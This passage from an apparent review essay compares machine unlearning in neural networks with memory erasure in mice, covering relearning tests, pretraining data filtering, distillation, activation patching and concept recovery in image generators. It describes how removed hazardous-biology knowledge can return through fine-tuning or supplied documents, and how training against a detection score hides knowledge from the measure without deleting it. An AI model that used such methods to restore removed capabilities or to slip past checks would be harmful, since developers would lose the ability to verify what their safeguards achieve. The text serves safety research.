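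Some models do resist relearning from part of the forget set. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) retrained a model on two of five unlearned topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps and 9 after 1,000. The other answers may be gone, but under the linear theory it could also be that training on those two topics didn't move the weights in the directions needed to restore the other three.

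## What separates deletion from suppression

A model that resists one kind of retraining may still recover the material after another, so a failure to relearn does not by itself show that the material is gone. A better test is to compare a network with the reference model retrained without the material, or a mouse with a similar mouse that never had the lesson. Deletion has succeeded if the two respond alike to every cue, intervention and relearning test.

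### Why passing tests is not enough

A single test that finds a difference proves that the old training left something behind, but passing a test rules out only the traces that test can detect. Siddiqui and colleagues tried a common privacy test, which uses a network's loss on a picture to guess whether the picture was in its training data. The test was right 52.2 percent of the time for the retrained reference model and 51.6 percent for a network treated with SCRUB, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. SCRUB therefore seemed to have removed every sign of the forgotten pictures, yet fine-tuning on the retain set brought nearly all of those pictures back.

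The form of the question also affects the result. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compares direct questions with multi-hop ones, which require a model to combine several facts. With five unlearning methods, most of the tested models revealed more forgotten knowledge through multi-hop questions. The results of relearning tests also depend on how the test is run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that a method called RepNoise held up fairly well against several kinds of retraining but did much worse when they slightly disturbed the weights first.

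Even if a test recovers none of 300 randomly chosen forgotten facts, it could still recover as many as 1 percent of all the forgotten facts, at 95 percent confidence. This limit doesn't apply to tests that nobody has tried.

Knowing how a learner was made can settle whether it retains something when tests cannot. A model trained from scratch without the forget set meets the criterion by construction. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a version that takes less compute. A developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and later retrains only the models that saw the forget set. In the worst case this still takes too much compute, and the combined model can be less accurate. Neuroscientists cannot rebuild a mouse without one of its memories, so they have to rely on tests.

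### Erasing memories at the synapse

Extinction can stop a fear while leaving the memory in place. An animal repeatedly hears a tone or visits a box without a shock until it no longer freezes. *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which the fear can return: with time, after another frightening event, or when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the fear. Researchers treat the absence of all three as a sign of erasure. Rats met this standard if extinction began between ten minutes and an hour after a single reminder. But these tests measure fear in response to natural cues, which cannot retrieve a silent engram, so an animal whose memory had only become silent could also pass.

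Other researchers have acted directly on synapses. If synapses store memories, then undoing the changes that learning made in them should erase the memory, according to a set of criteria in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*

In 2014 Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues used light to switch a memory off and back on in rats. As Guo and colleagues explain, the rats first learned to associate a foot shock with light stimulation of the fibres that carry sound signals to the amygdala. One pattern of light then caused long-term depression, a lasting weakening of the synapses, and the rats lost their fear. Another pattern caused long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening, and the fear came back. *What is memory?* describes this as consistent with the idea that connections between engram cells can remain after they lose their extra strength.

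The weakening therefore suppressed the memory rather than deleting it, provided that the same strengthening would not frighten a rat that had never learned the association. It might, because the cue was itself stimulation of those fibres, and stronger synapses could make that stimulation frightening without any memory. The review of synaptic storage gives some reason to doubt this possibility, since it found very little evidence that anyone can create a memory by producing synaptic changes in an untrained animal.

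A memory can also survive because the brain stores it somewhere else. In *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, weakening certain synapses with light 24 hours after training impaired a fear memory, but doing so about five minutes after training did not. In animals that had received the early treatment, weakening the same synapses a day later also had no effect on the memory. The memory had apparently formed at other synapses.

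In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues removed a skill from mice by shrinking dendritic spines. They made a light-activated form of Rac1 that gathers in recently strengthened spines, and trained the mice to stay on a rotating rod. When they used light to shrink those spines in the motor cortex, the mice lost the skill. The mice could still perform another task learned earlier, so the treatment had not just made them clumsy. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution* notes that this tool cannot reverse the damage to the spines.

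This makes deletion more plausible than in Nabavi's rats, but does not prove it. The mice given anisomycin in 2015 had also lost the extra spines on their engram cells, and activating those cells with light still produced recall. A better test would be whether mice with shrunken spines take as long to relearn the rod as untrained mice take to learn it.

Abdou, Shehata and colleagues (2018) came closer to deletion in *Synapse-specific representation of the identity of overlapping memory engrams*. They produced complete amnesia for a feared tone, whereas the amnesia in the 2015 study was probably incomplete. When they then used light to stimulate the fibres that carry sound to the amygdala, the mice still did not recall the fear. The researchers conclude that the engram no longer existed in that circuit.

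A damaged amygdala could have produced the same result, but a second memory makes this unlikely. The mice learned to fear two tones five hours apart, and the two memories shared neurons in the amygdala but used different neurons in the auditory cortex (Medical Xpress, 2018). Complete amnesia for one memory left the other intact, so the shared neurons could still produce fear. In another experiment, the researchers used light to weaken only the synapses specific to the 7 kHz tone, and the mice lost their fear of that tone but still feared the 2 kHz tone.

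The conclusion holds only for that circuit. Abdou and colleagues stimulated the fibres that feed into the amygdala, so their signal had to cross the synapses between those fibres and the engram cells. Shining light directly on the engram cells bypasses those synapses and might still have produced some fear. Part of the memory might also have survived in the auditory cortex.

Newer work suggests that a silent memory differs physically from an absent one. *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall* reports that a single injection of anisomycin kept synapses between engram cells from growing larger but largely allowed them to form. Blocking protein synthesis for six hours, which abolished recall triggered by light, prevented both the growth and the formation of these synapses. Combining two drugs also impaired recall triggered by light, but the researchers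 did not measure synapses in that experiment. They also tested each group separately (7 mice given both drugs, 8 given anisomycin alone) instead of comparing how strongly the groups responded. The mice received the drugs right after training, so the drugs probably prevented the memory from forming fully rather than deleting an existing one.

Nabavi's experiment shows suppression. Hayashi-Takagi's and Abdou's may show deletion within one part of the brain. Abdou's is the better candidate because an artificial cue also failed to bring back the memory.

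### Leaving the material out of training

Developers of neural networks can avoid the problem by never teaching the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with biology that stands in for knowledge about biological weapons. They filtered the training text as follows:

1. A language model extracted specialist terms from scientific papers on the topic. After a second check, 6,178 terms remained.
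2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92 percent of the documents in the main training stage contained too few to be suspicious, and the researchers kept them.
3. In the strong version of the filter, they discarded all the others. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the suspicious documents from the final training stage, which reduced the share discarded there from 9.4 to 5.0 percent.
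4. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text. To keep the total at 550 billion tokens, they repeated some of it.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazard-related biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
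| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, the filtered models did about as well as chance. When the models saw all the options, they still scored above the 25 percent expected from guessing, which could reflect leftover knowledge or skill at multiple-choice tests. Always choosing the longest answer gives 46 percent on the original version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

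Some knowledge may also have got past the filter, because the list of terms missed 2 percent of the on-topic documents in a check on labelled documents. In the more varied of two test sets, 56 percent of the documents it caught were about something else, so the strong filter also discards much harmless text.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. Filtering held up far longer than earlier safeguards, which usually failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, whereas an unfiltered model treated with Circuit Breakers quickly regained its knowledge.

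Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. The added computation is this small only if the developer knows what to remove before training starts, because filtering a finished model's data means retraining the model.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A web search tool could supply the same kind of information. Adding Circuit Breakers made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

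A model that never had the knowledge can still answer from a supplied document, so such an answer does not show that deletion failed. Deleting knowledge does not remove the ability to acquire it. Filtering also seems less useful against general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents, because a model can pick up a tendency without precise knowledge.

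### Copying the behaviour into new weights

If a model has already learned the material, a developer can try to transfer only its permitted behaviour to a new model. Lee and colleagues first tested whether it is enough to make a model match the behaviour of a reference model that never learned the material. They trained a network with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference network on English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to give the same output probabilities as the reference network on both languages, until the two nearly agreed.

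They then taught both networks Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and using the most successful result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The formerly bilingual network learned Korean much faster than the reference model, even though their answers had been almost identical before this training. A third network, trained from random weights to imitate the same reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. Networks that had unlearned multiplication and division showed the same pattern.

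The trace that made the difference was in the old weights, which the random network never received. Lee and colleagues turned this into a method called Unlearn-and-Distill:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model until it no longer shows the unwanted capability.
2. Create a new model of the same design with random weights.
3. Train the new model to reproduce the unlearned model's output probabilities on the original training text. This kind of imitation is called distillation.

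The new models relearned the unwanted capability much more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. This approach also needs far fewer labelled examples than filtering does, less than 0.01 percent of the training data in these experiments. But the result depends on how well the initial unlearning worked. In the arithmetic task, representation misdirection (RMU) left 6.8 percent accuracy on multiplication and division, the skills to be removed, and only 62 percent on addition and subtraction, the skills to be kept. Another method left 1.3 percent and 80 percent, respectively. The new model that imitated the RMU model was less resistant to relearning, though still more resistant than a model that had only been unlearned.

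Training the new model takes as many updates as training the original did. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both equal to 1 the copy is completely random. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40 percent of its value and gains noise at 6 percent of the usual size for a new network. The researchers then repair the copy by distillation until it regains at least 95 percent of the unlearned model's performance on permitted tasks, or until the training text runs out. More damage slows relearning, but the repair then takes more computation. At its strongest setting, this method resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent as much computation.

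Those results come from small networks built for the experiment. Lee and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, but limited resources meant they could repair it with only 0.015 percent as much text as its original training used. With α = 0.25, its general knowledge score fell from 55 to 49 percent. With α = 0.6, it fell to 25 percent, no better than guessing. At α = 0.25, the model resisted relearning better than after unlearning alone, but other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. The researchers expect companies with more computing power and the original data to do better, but nobody has shown this at that scale.

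### Moving the weights away

Siddiqui and colleagues also damaged and repaired networks, but without a second model to imitate. Their finding that networks resist relearning better when unlearning has moved the weights further suggested two methods. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes the network on the retain set. The other fine-tunes on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights:

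total loss = (loss on *R*) − λ · (distance from the original weights)

Here λ sets how much the distance counts. Both methods helped on Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs than those in the main experiment:

| Network | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | After fine-tuning on the retain set | Accuracy on new pictures after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
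| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Added noise | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| Rewarded distance | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

The new methods ended much closer to the reference than SCRUB did, but still 10 to 15 percentage points above it, so by the criterion they had not fully deleted the pictures. They also lowered accuracy on new pictures by about two points.

In the main experiments, unlearning took about 2.5 hours and the original training about 3, so there is little reason to prefer unlearning to retraining from scratch. But adding noise can be much faster. On CIFAR-10, a single pass through the data limited later recovery to 61 percent, and 100 passes lowered this only to 59 percent. Rewarding distance was less dependable. With the same settings, it failed to protect a network twice the size.

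### Predicting recovery from inside a model

Retraining a model to see what comes back is slow, so researchers have looked for signs of recovery in its activations. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a measure called J-Access and applied it to 398 models that had unlearned some of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. They asked about a forgotten author without giving the name, kept only the questions that the model also answered without the name, and checked whether the name was still detectable in the model's intermediate activations.

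To do this, they estimated how a small change in an intermediate layer usually affects a later one. This let them translate the intermediate activations into a ranking of possible next tokens. If part of the author's name was among the top ten at any of the layers and positions they checked, the name counted as accessible. They calculated the share *A* of questions for which this happened and compared it with two other models:

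J-Access = (*A* of the unlearned model − *A* of the reference) / (*A* of the original − *A* of the reference)

Suppose names are accessible for 80 percent of questions in the original model, 20 percent in the reference and 50 percent in the unlearned model. The score is then (50 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 0.5. An unlearned model scores 0 if it matches the reference and 1 if it matches the original. The median across all the models was 0.69, and 85 percent of them had more accessible names than the reference.

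To test whether the score predicts recovery, Song and colleagues retrained a selection of the models on some forgotten authors and tested them on others. They retrained the reference model the same way and subtracted its gains. Models with higher scores tended to need fewer steps to recover (rank correlation −0.70) and to recover somewhat more answers (0.35). The correlation with recovered answers rose to 0.71 when the researchers looked for other words from the answers as well as names, and compared only models treated with the same method.

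The prediction was weakest among models that had passed a standard test of forgetting, which is where developers most need it. The correlation there was only 0.18. The score also could not predict which facts would return. Given one fact that came back and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 50.4 percent of the time, which is about chance. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route shared by many facts, so the score measures how badly that route is blocked rather than what happened to each fact. This fits the linear account, in which one shared displacement hides many facts.

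Low recovery after retraining can also be misleading, because it can mean that the material is gone, that it never left, or that the model is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) sorts unlearned models by what unlearning did to them. Models recovered most when their internals had changed without a general collapse, and the methods that looked best before retraining allowed the most recovery afterwards. Models that unlearning had barely changed recovered little, presumably because they had lost little. On Llama 3.1 8B, three collapsed models also recovered little, at most 1.2 percentage points, but retraining partly repaired a collapsed model of another kind.

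### Training against the predictor

A developer with a measure that predicts recovery might add it to the unlearning objective and train the model to lower it. Song and colleagues tried this, with three runs at each strength of the penalty:

| Model | J-Access | Share of forgotten answers that returned |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 28% |
| Medium penalty | 0.57 | 35% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 39% |
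| Gradient difference, deep deletion | 0.09 | 2.5% |
| Gradient difference, shallow deletion | 0.62 | 80% |

As the penalty grew, the score improved but more of the forgotten answers returned. The last two rows show models trained without the penalty. Song and colleagues chose these models using a separate measure of how deeply the knowledge had been removed, and in them a low score did go with low recovery.

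The score can fall because training removes the knowledge, or because it changes the activations so that the measure no longer detects knowledge that is still there. Models trained for other purposes are under no particular pressure to hide knowledge in this way, so a low score is informative. Once the score is part of the objective, training makes whichever change lowers it most easily, and hiding a name from a few layers may take much smaller changes than removing it from the weights. The separate measure of deletion stayed almost the same throughout (0.75, 0.78 and 0.76), which supports this explanation.

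The experiment tested only one form of penalty, which lowered the score modestly. The models' general performance also fell, from 0.53 to 0.47, so the penalty may have done other damage that made them easier to retrain. The separate measure might fail in the same way if developers trained against it. They can reduce this risk by holding back some cues, interventions and relearning tests until they have finished training and chosen the final model.

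## How far the comparison between brains and networks holds

Shining light on a mouse's engram cells and fine-tuning an unlearned model can both bring back a lost response, but the light makes existing cells fire, while fine-tuning changes the model's weights. In the 2015 experiment on drug-induced amnesia, mice that had frozen under the light still failed to recall the training box a day later, so the light had not retrained them. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that fine-tuning produces a new model instead of probing the unlearned one. On this view, it is more telling to test what prompts alone can recover from the unlearned model, and they did recover some of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

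The objection matters most for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, where outsiders can write prompts but cannot access the weights. It matters less when the question is whether a trace survived. If an unlearned model relearns faster than a retrained reference model given the same fine-tuning, the difference must come from what its weights held beforehand. Fine-tuning is therefore a fair test of storage, but it is more like a reminder, such as the five minutes that mice spent with objects they had forgotten, than like reactivating engram cells with light.

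### Matching the parts

| In mice | Closest counterpart in networks | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged engram cells | Activations that the original model produces for the material | Tagging has to happen during learning, but researchers can record activations at any time |
| Light on those cells | Changing activations while the weights stay fixed | Pulses of light contain no information about the memory, but copied activations can |
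| Natural cue, such as the training box | Prompt | A prompt can contain part of the answer |
| Reminder | Brief fine-tuning, or related text in the prompt | Text in the prompt leaves no lasting change |
| Amnesic drug | Unlearning | The drug affects whatever the animal has just learned or recalled, while unlearning targets chosen material |
| Untrained mouse | Retrained reference model | Two mice also differ in ways unrelated to the lesson |

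Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, recommend comparing experimental questions in this way rather than comparing anatomy. Helping with retrieval does not make part of a model an artificial hippocampus. They also ask researchers to separate temporary effects from lasting ones. This is easy in a network, because changed activations vanish when the calculation ends and changed weights stay, but harder in a brain, where activity can itself alter synapses. The lasting recoveries under light in the sleep-deprived mice and the Alzheimer's mice are therefore partly comparable to fine-tuning, which changes weights.

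Prompts match natural cues fairly well. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) applies the encoding specificity principle to attention, the part of a language model that lets the calculation for one token draw on earlier tokens. The principle fits the unlearned model that could name invented authors once it was given the opening words of the standard answer. But this result is predictable without a theory of human memory, because training makes a word more probable after the particular words that came before it.

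Drugs that disrupt memory are a poor match for unlearning. Anisomycin works when given within hours of learning and blocks protein synthesis regardless of what the animal learned, whereas a developer may apply unlearning long after training and target one topic. Extinction is often a better counterpart, because the animal learns a new response to the old cue, much as a model does when a developer trains it to answer "I don't know". In both cases, new training suppresses the old response, which can return without anyone teaching it again. Gradient ascent has no obvious counterpart, because researchers cannot run an animal's training in reverse.

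### Copying activations between models

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, comes closest to optogenetic recall. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on all the invented authors in TOFU and another copy on all but 5 percent of the material. They asked both models the same questions about the missing authors. At one layer, they replaced the second model's activations for the latest token with those of the fully trained model, then let the second model finish its computation. On its own, the second model predicted 61 percent of the answer tokens correctly, presumably because many can be guessed from grammar and the question. With the copied activations, it predicted all of them correctly.

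The layer from which patching recovered knowledge varied widely between inputs. Patching only one early layer could therefore miss knowledge that was there, just as stimulating CA1 with light at the wrong pulse rate failed to produce recall.

Copying the original model's activations into an unlearned model and seeing the answer return does not show that the unlearned model still stored the answer. The answer also appeared when activations were copied into a model that had never learned about the authors in question, so the activations must have brought it with them. In mice, by contrast, light produced no fear if the memory had never formed. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attempts to recover target knowledge by restoring original activations and weights. Such experiments can show which components the unlearning changed, but showing that the knowledge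 survived elsewhere requires a control model that never had it.

Copying in the opposite direction avoids the problem. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, put the unlearned model's activations into the original model, which can turn them into an answer if the information is there. They do the same with activations from the retrained reference model and compare how far each lowers the log-probability of the correct answer:

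share erased at a layer = (fall with the unlearned model's activations) / (fall with the reference model's activations)

If the reference model's activations lower the log-probability of a name by 2.0 and the unlearned model's lower it by 0.5, a quarter of the knowledge at that layer is gone. The researchers cap the share at 1, ignore layers where the reference model's activations make almost no difference, and give more weight to layers where they make a large one. As a check, they scored a small model trained without half of the forgotten material and got 0.496. They also scored 30 models trained on the material and 30 trained without it, and the score ranked a random pair, one from each group, correctly 97 percent of the time.

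This measure still depends on the prompt. If the prompt doesn't trigger the surviving trace, the activations will contain little of it, and the material will look erased even though fine-tuning might restore it. Similarly, a researcher who only recorded cells while the mouse explored the training box would miss a silent engram.

Using a probe, a small classifier trained to find information in a model's activations, resembles counting reactivated cells under a microscope. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the rest of the model can use it.

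### Calculating an engram

Kwon and colleagues make the most direct transfer from neuroscience. They try to calculate which part of a network's weights forms the engram of a concept, such as "cat" in a network that recognises ten kinds of object. They take four criteria from engram research:

- **Specificity:** the engram affects cat pictures and leaves other pictures alone.
- **Reactivation:** it reproduces the internal activity that cat pictures cause.
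- **Sufficiency:** adding it to a network that knows nothing about cats makes the network recognise them.
- **Necessity:** removing it from the trained network takes that ability away.

A layer with weights *W* turns an input *x* into *Wx*. Write *X*⁺ for the inputs that cat pictures send to this layer and *X*⁻ for the inputs from all other pictures. The engram *W*⁺ should then give the same result as *W* on *X*⁺ and nothing on *X*⁻. The best compromise is

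*W*⁺ = *W* Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

where Σ⁺ = *X*⁺*X*⁺ᵀ records how strongly cat pictures use each direction of the input, and Σ⁻ records the same for the other pictures. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which works like an ordinary inverse but ignores directions that no picture uses. To unlearn cats, one replaces *W* with *W* − α*W*⁺, where α sets the strength.

Suppose there are only two directions, with Σ⁺ = diag(4, 1) and Σ⁻ = diag(0, 3). Cats alone use the first direction, while cats and other objects share the second. The sum of the two matrices is diag(4, 4), so

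Σ⁺ (Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)† = diag(4/4, 1/4) = diag(1, 0.25)

At α = 1, unlearning removes all the weight along the first direction and a quarter of the weight along the shared one. Three quarters of the response to cats along the shared direction therefore survives, and the response to other objects along it falls by a quarter. Under strict specificity, the shared direction would not change at all. Kwon and colleagues start from this strict rule but describe the result as a soft filter. In practice the side effects were small. When they removed one of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, accuracy on closely related classes (for example, oak trees when maple trees were removed) fell by an average of 0.80 percentage points, and accuracy on other classes hardly changed.

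The engram method matched the accuracy of retrained reference models well. The researchers scored agreement with the reference on the forgotten class, the retained classes and new pictures, then multiplied the three scores. On CIFAR-10, two reference models with different random seeds scored 0.999 against each other. The engram method scored 0.984, and the best competing method scored 0.956.

That result required α = 0.6, which the researchers found by trying values from 0.5 to 2 and comparing each outcome with the retrained model. A developer who already has the retrained model does not need to unlearn anything. At α = 0.6, 40 percent of the calculated engram also stayed in place. Removing all of it (α = 1) lowered agreement in accuracy to 0.930 but brought the network's internals closer to those of the retrained model. A measure of how clearly the network separates the forgotten class from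 the others was 0.410 in the retrained model, 0.379 at α = 1 and 0.611 at α = 0.6.

On TOFU, the researchers used a language model with about 1 billion weights and varied the strength from layer to layer. After unlearning with this method, the model repeated forgotten answers word for word less often than with any competing method. But the method scored 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the best method, on tests of whether someone could tell that the model had trained on the material. Those tests come closer to the strict definition of unlearning. The method's advantage is that it takes only about two minutes and roughly a thirtieth of the computation that other methods need.

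Kwon and colleagues report tests of accuracy, internal similarity and privacy, but no relearning test, so they have not shown that the memory was deleted. One of their results gives a reason to doubt that it was. Changing only three kinds of weights, called queries, keys and gates, worked as well as changing every kind, while changing all the others mostly failed. They conclude that the memory resides in those three kinds. But queries and keys determine which earlier tokens a calculation draws on, and gates determine how strongly individual units respond. The edit left the weights that pass the content onwards unchanged, so it may have cut off access to the memory, as weak synapses do in amnesic mice. Comparing how the edited model and the reference model relearn the material would help to show whether the memory was deleted or only made inaccessible.

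The word "engram" also fits only loosely, because this formula uses the full trained weights rather than just the change from learning. When the researchers used only the change from fine-tuning, the overall score on TOFU fell from 0.82 to 0.45. They attribute the drop to each layer's edit changing the next layer's input. They also acknowledge that their method finds a working part of the finished network, not a record of how it learned.

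The formula also didn't require neuroscience. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a 2024 method for image generators, differs only in adding a small constant to every direction before inverting. Kwon and colleagues point this out, and their version did better on TOFU (0.82 against 0.66 overall).

### Relearning in image generators

The researchers behind *Memory Self-Regeneration* did run relearning tests, on UCE among other methods. They took versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion that had unlearned a concept, such as parachutes or nudity. From six pictures of the concept they made 33 by blending, and used these to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for 500 steps. They then calculated how much of the lost ability had returned:

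recovery = (after relearning − after unlearning) / (original − after unlearning)

| Unlearning method | Recovery, nudity | Recovery, parachutes |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 60% | 81% |
| SalUn | 8% | 85% |
| EraseDiff | 7% | 52% |
| UCE | 19% | not tested |
| AdvUnlearn | 18% | 4% |
| ScissorHands | 0% | 0% |

The researchers call forgetting "short-term" if the concept returns easily and "long-term" if it does not. The terms come from human memory, where they refer to how long information lasts, but the experiments don't measure time. "Reversible" and "irreversible", the words that Xu and colleagues use, mean much the same and are harder to misread. The label for a method can also vary by concept. SalUn's forgetting counts as long-term for nudity, but the concept of parachutes came back almost completely after SalUn removed it.

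Some of the scores are low because unlearning broke the image generator. After EraseDiff, a standard measure of the distance between generated images and real photographs rose from 17 to 233. Relearning brought it down to 59, so part of the training went into repairing the generator. The generator treated with ScissorHands showed no recovery of nudity and remained badly damaged, at 118 on the same measure.

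High recovery is also hard to interpret, because the adapter may have taught the generator the concept anew. Developers commonly use such adapters to teach a generator something new from a few pictures. The recovery score can't separate recall from first learning, because it compares the relearned generator with the original and the unlearned one, but not with one that never learned the concept. The researchers' best evidence for recall is that an adapter trained only on pictures of nude men also restored pictures of nude women. But a generator that can still draw women might apply a newly learned concept of nudity to them.

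The results for UCE show why one kind of test is not enough. After relearning, ordinary prompts produced nudity in 37 percent of cases, but prompts found by an automated search had done so in 80 percent before any relearning. Better cues therefore revealed more than relearning did, whereas in the language models that Xu and colleagues studied, only relearning reliably restored what was lost. A prompt found by a long search may itself carry information about the concept, so the 80 percent may overstate what the model had retained. UCE closely resembles the engram formula, so the same tests are worth running on that formula, though results from an image generator may not carry over.

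### Connected facts

According to a theory of human memory called spreading activation, thinking of one concept partly activates the concepts connected to it, so well-connected facts are easier to recall. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025, revised 2026) use this theory to predict that if unlearning only suppresses answers and leaves the connections in place, well-connected facts will still leak most.

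They built one network of connections from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators, linking names that appear together. Each prompt received a score based on the names in it:

score = Σ (times the prompt mentions a name) × 0.85^(links to the nearest central name)

A prompt that mentions one central character and one character two links away scores 1 + 0.85² ≈ 1.72. Before unlearning, four language models recalled more from prompts with higher scores, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 after unlearning that trained the models to give generic continuations. After gradient ascent, they became negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25.

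The researchers conclude that the generic continuations leave the connections in place, while gradient ascent damages them. A well-connected fact shares weights with many other facts in the forget set, so training against each of those facts harms it too. This second step relies on catastrophic interference, which neural network researchers have known about since the 1980s, rather than on theories of human memory.

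To test cause and effect, Shah and colleagues rewrote prompts to raise or lower their scores. Raising the scores increased recall from 0.11 to 0.69 after the generic continuations and reduced it from 0.13 to 0.04 after gradient ascent. But the rewritten prompts also contained more information. "Hermione cast a spell to protect her friends during the battle" became a sentence that named the spell, two of the friends and the battle. Tulving and Pearlstone could estimate how many words their students had guessed from the category names, but this experiment has no such correction. The models that graded the answers were also told to judge what share of a response was verifiable, and they were given only the response, without the prompt or a correct answer. A model being tested could therefore earn credit by repeating true details from the prompt.

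Another of their results conflicts with the explanation. Prompts that appealed to authority, for example by addressing the model as a school records official, had the highest scores on average. After gradient ascent they should have produced less recall than direct questions, but they produced more in all eight combinations, by 5 to 17 percentage points. The change of sign is consistent enough to justify a follow-up with fixed questions and known answers. Even if the follow-up found a negative correlation, that would not show that gradient ascent had deleted anything, because suppressed facts can return after retraining.

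### Differences that remain

Light can revive one memory without much affecting others because each memory involves only some of the cells in the dentate gyrus. In a network, most weights contribute to calculations on every topic. The difference is one of degree, since the two meetings in the social-memory experiment shared many tagged cells and light still restored the right memory. But overlap is a bigger obstacle for unlearning than for light, because unlearning has to remove the shared part without damaging other knowledge, while light only has to activate enough of the right cells. Salehjahromi and colleagues find that nobody can yet delete one memory or association in people, animals or language models without affecting related knowledge.

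The memories also differ. A mouse that freezes may be recalling a single event that lasted a few minutes. A language model can state a fact without any memory of a specific episode that taught it, and the fact may have appeared in thousands of its training documents. The silent-engram experiments are a particularly poor guide to capabilities, which involve solving problems the learner has never seen. Better comparisons are skills and languages, such as the balancing skill that mice lost when their dendritic spines shrank, or the Korean consonants that adoptees learned faster.

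Forgetting in the brain may also have a purpose. If separate cells drive forgetting and the environment can reverse it, as some of the mouse studies suggest, keeping a hidden trace could help an animal whose old surroundings return. A network keeps a trace after unlearning only because the developer's training objective did not require removing it. So even if brains turned out to erase almost nothing, this would not mean that networks cannot erase what they have learned. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data always works, however much computation it takes.

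The greatest advantage of networks as research subjects is that they can be copied exactly. A researcher can run every test on a fresh copy of the same model, whereas a mouse learns from each test and may respond differently to the next. A stored model also stays the same until someone changes its weights, while in an animal an extinguished fear can return with time alone, and new neurons can blur an old memory.

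### What each field can borrow

Neuroscientists could adopt Deeb and Roger's design for unrelated facts by teaching mice several unrelated associations, causing amnesia for all of them, retraining some and testing the rest. If the associations that were not retrained also recovered, that would point to a shared obstacle, provided that mice that had never learned them showed no such gain. Salehjahromi and colleagues suggest borrowing the checks that researchers use after editing a fact in a language model. For instance, after making an animal treat a feared box as safe, an experimenter would test whether the change extends to similar boxes, leaves other fears intact, lasts, and survives stress or a change of surroundings.

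They add that a result in a language model is a hypothesis about the brain, not evidence about it. A stronger inference is possible when someone argues that a lasting trace requires a particular biological process. A network that keeps such a trace without that process is a counterexample, as the speech networks were for critical periods.

Unlearning researchers could borrow the habit of varying the strength of an intervention, since dim light separated amnesic mice from healthy ones when bright light did not. A similar test could add the original model's activations to an unlearned model in gradually increasing amounts:

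mixed activations = (1 − *s*) · own activations + *s* · original model's activations

A model that never learned the material may still answer correctly at *s* = 1, so a correct answer there is weak evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning. But if the unlearned model starts answering correctly at a clearly lower *s* than the retrained reference model, its own activations must already supply part of the answer.
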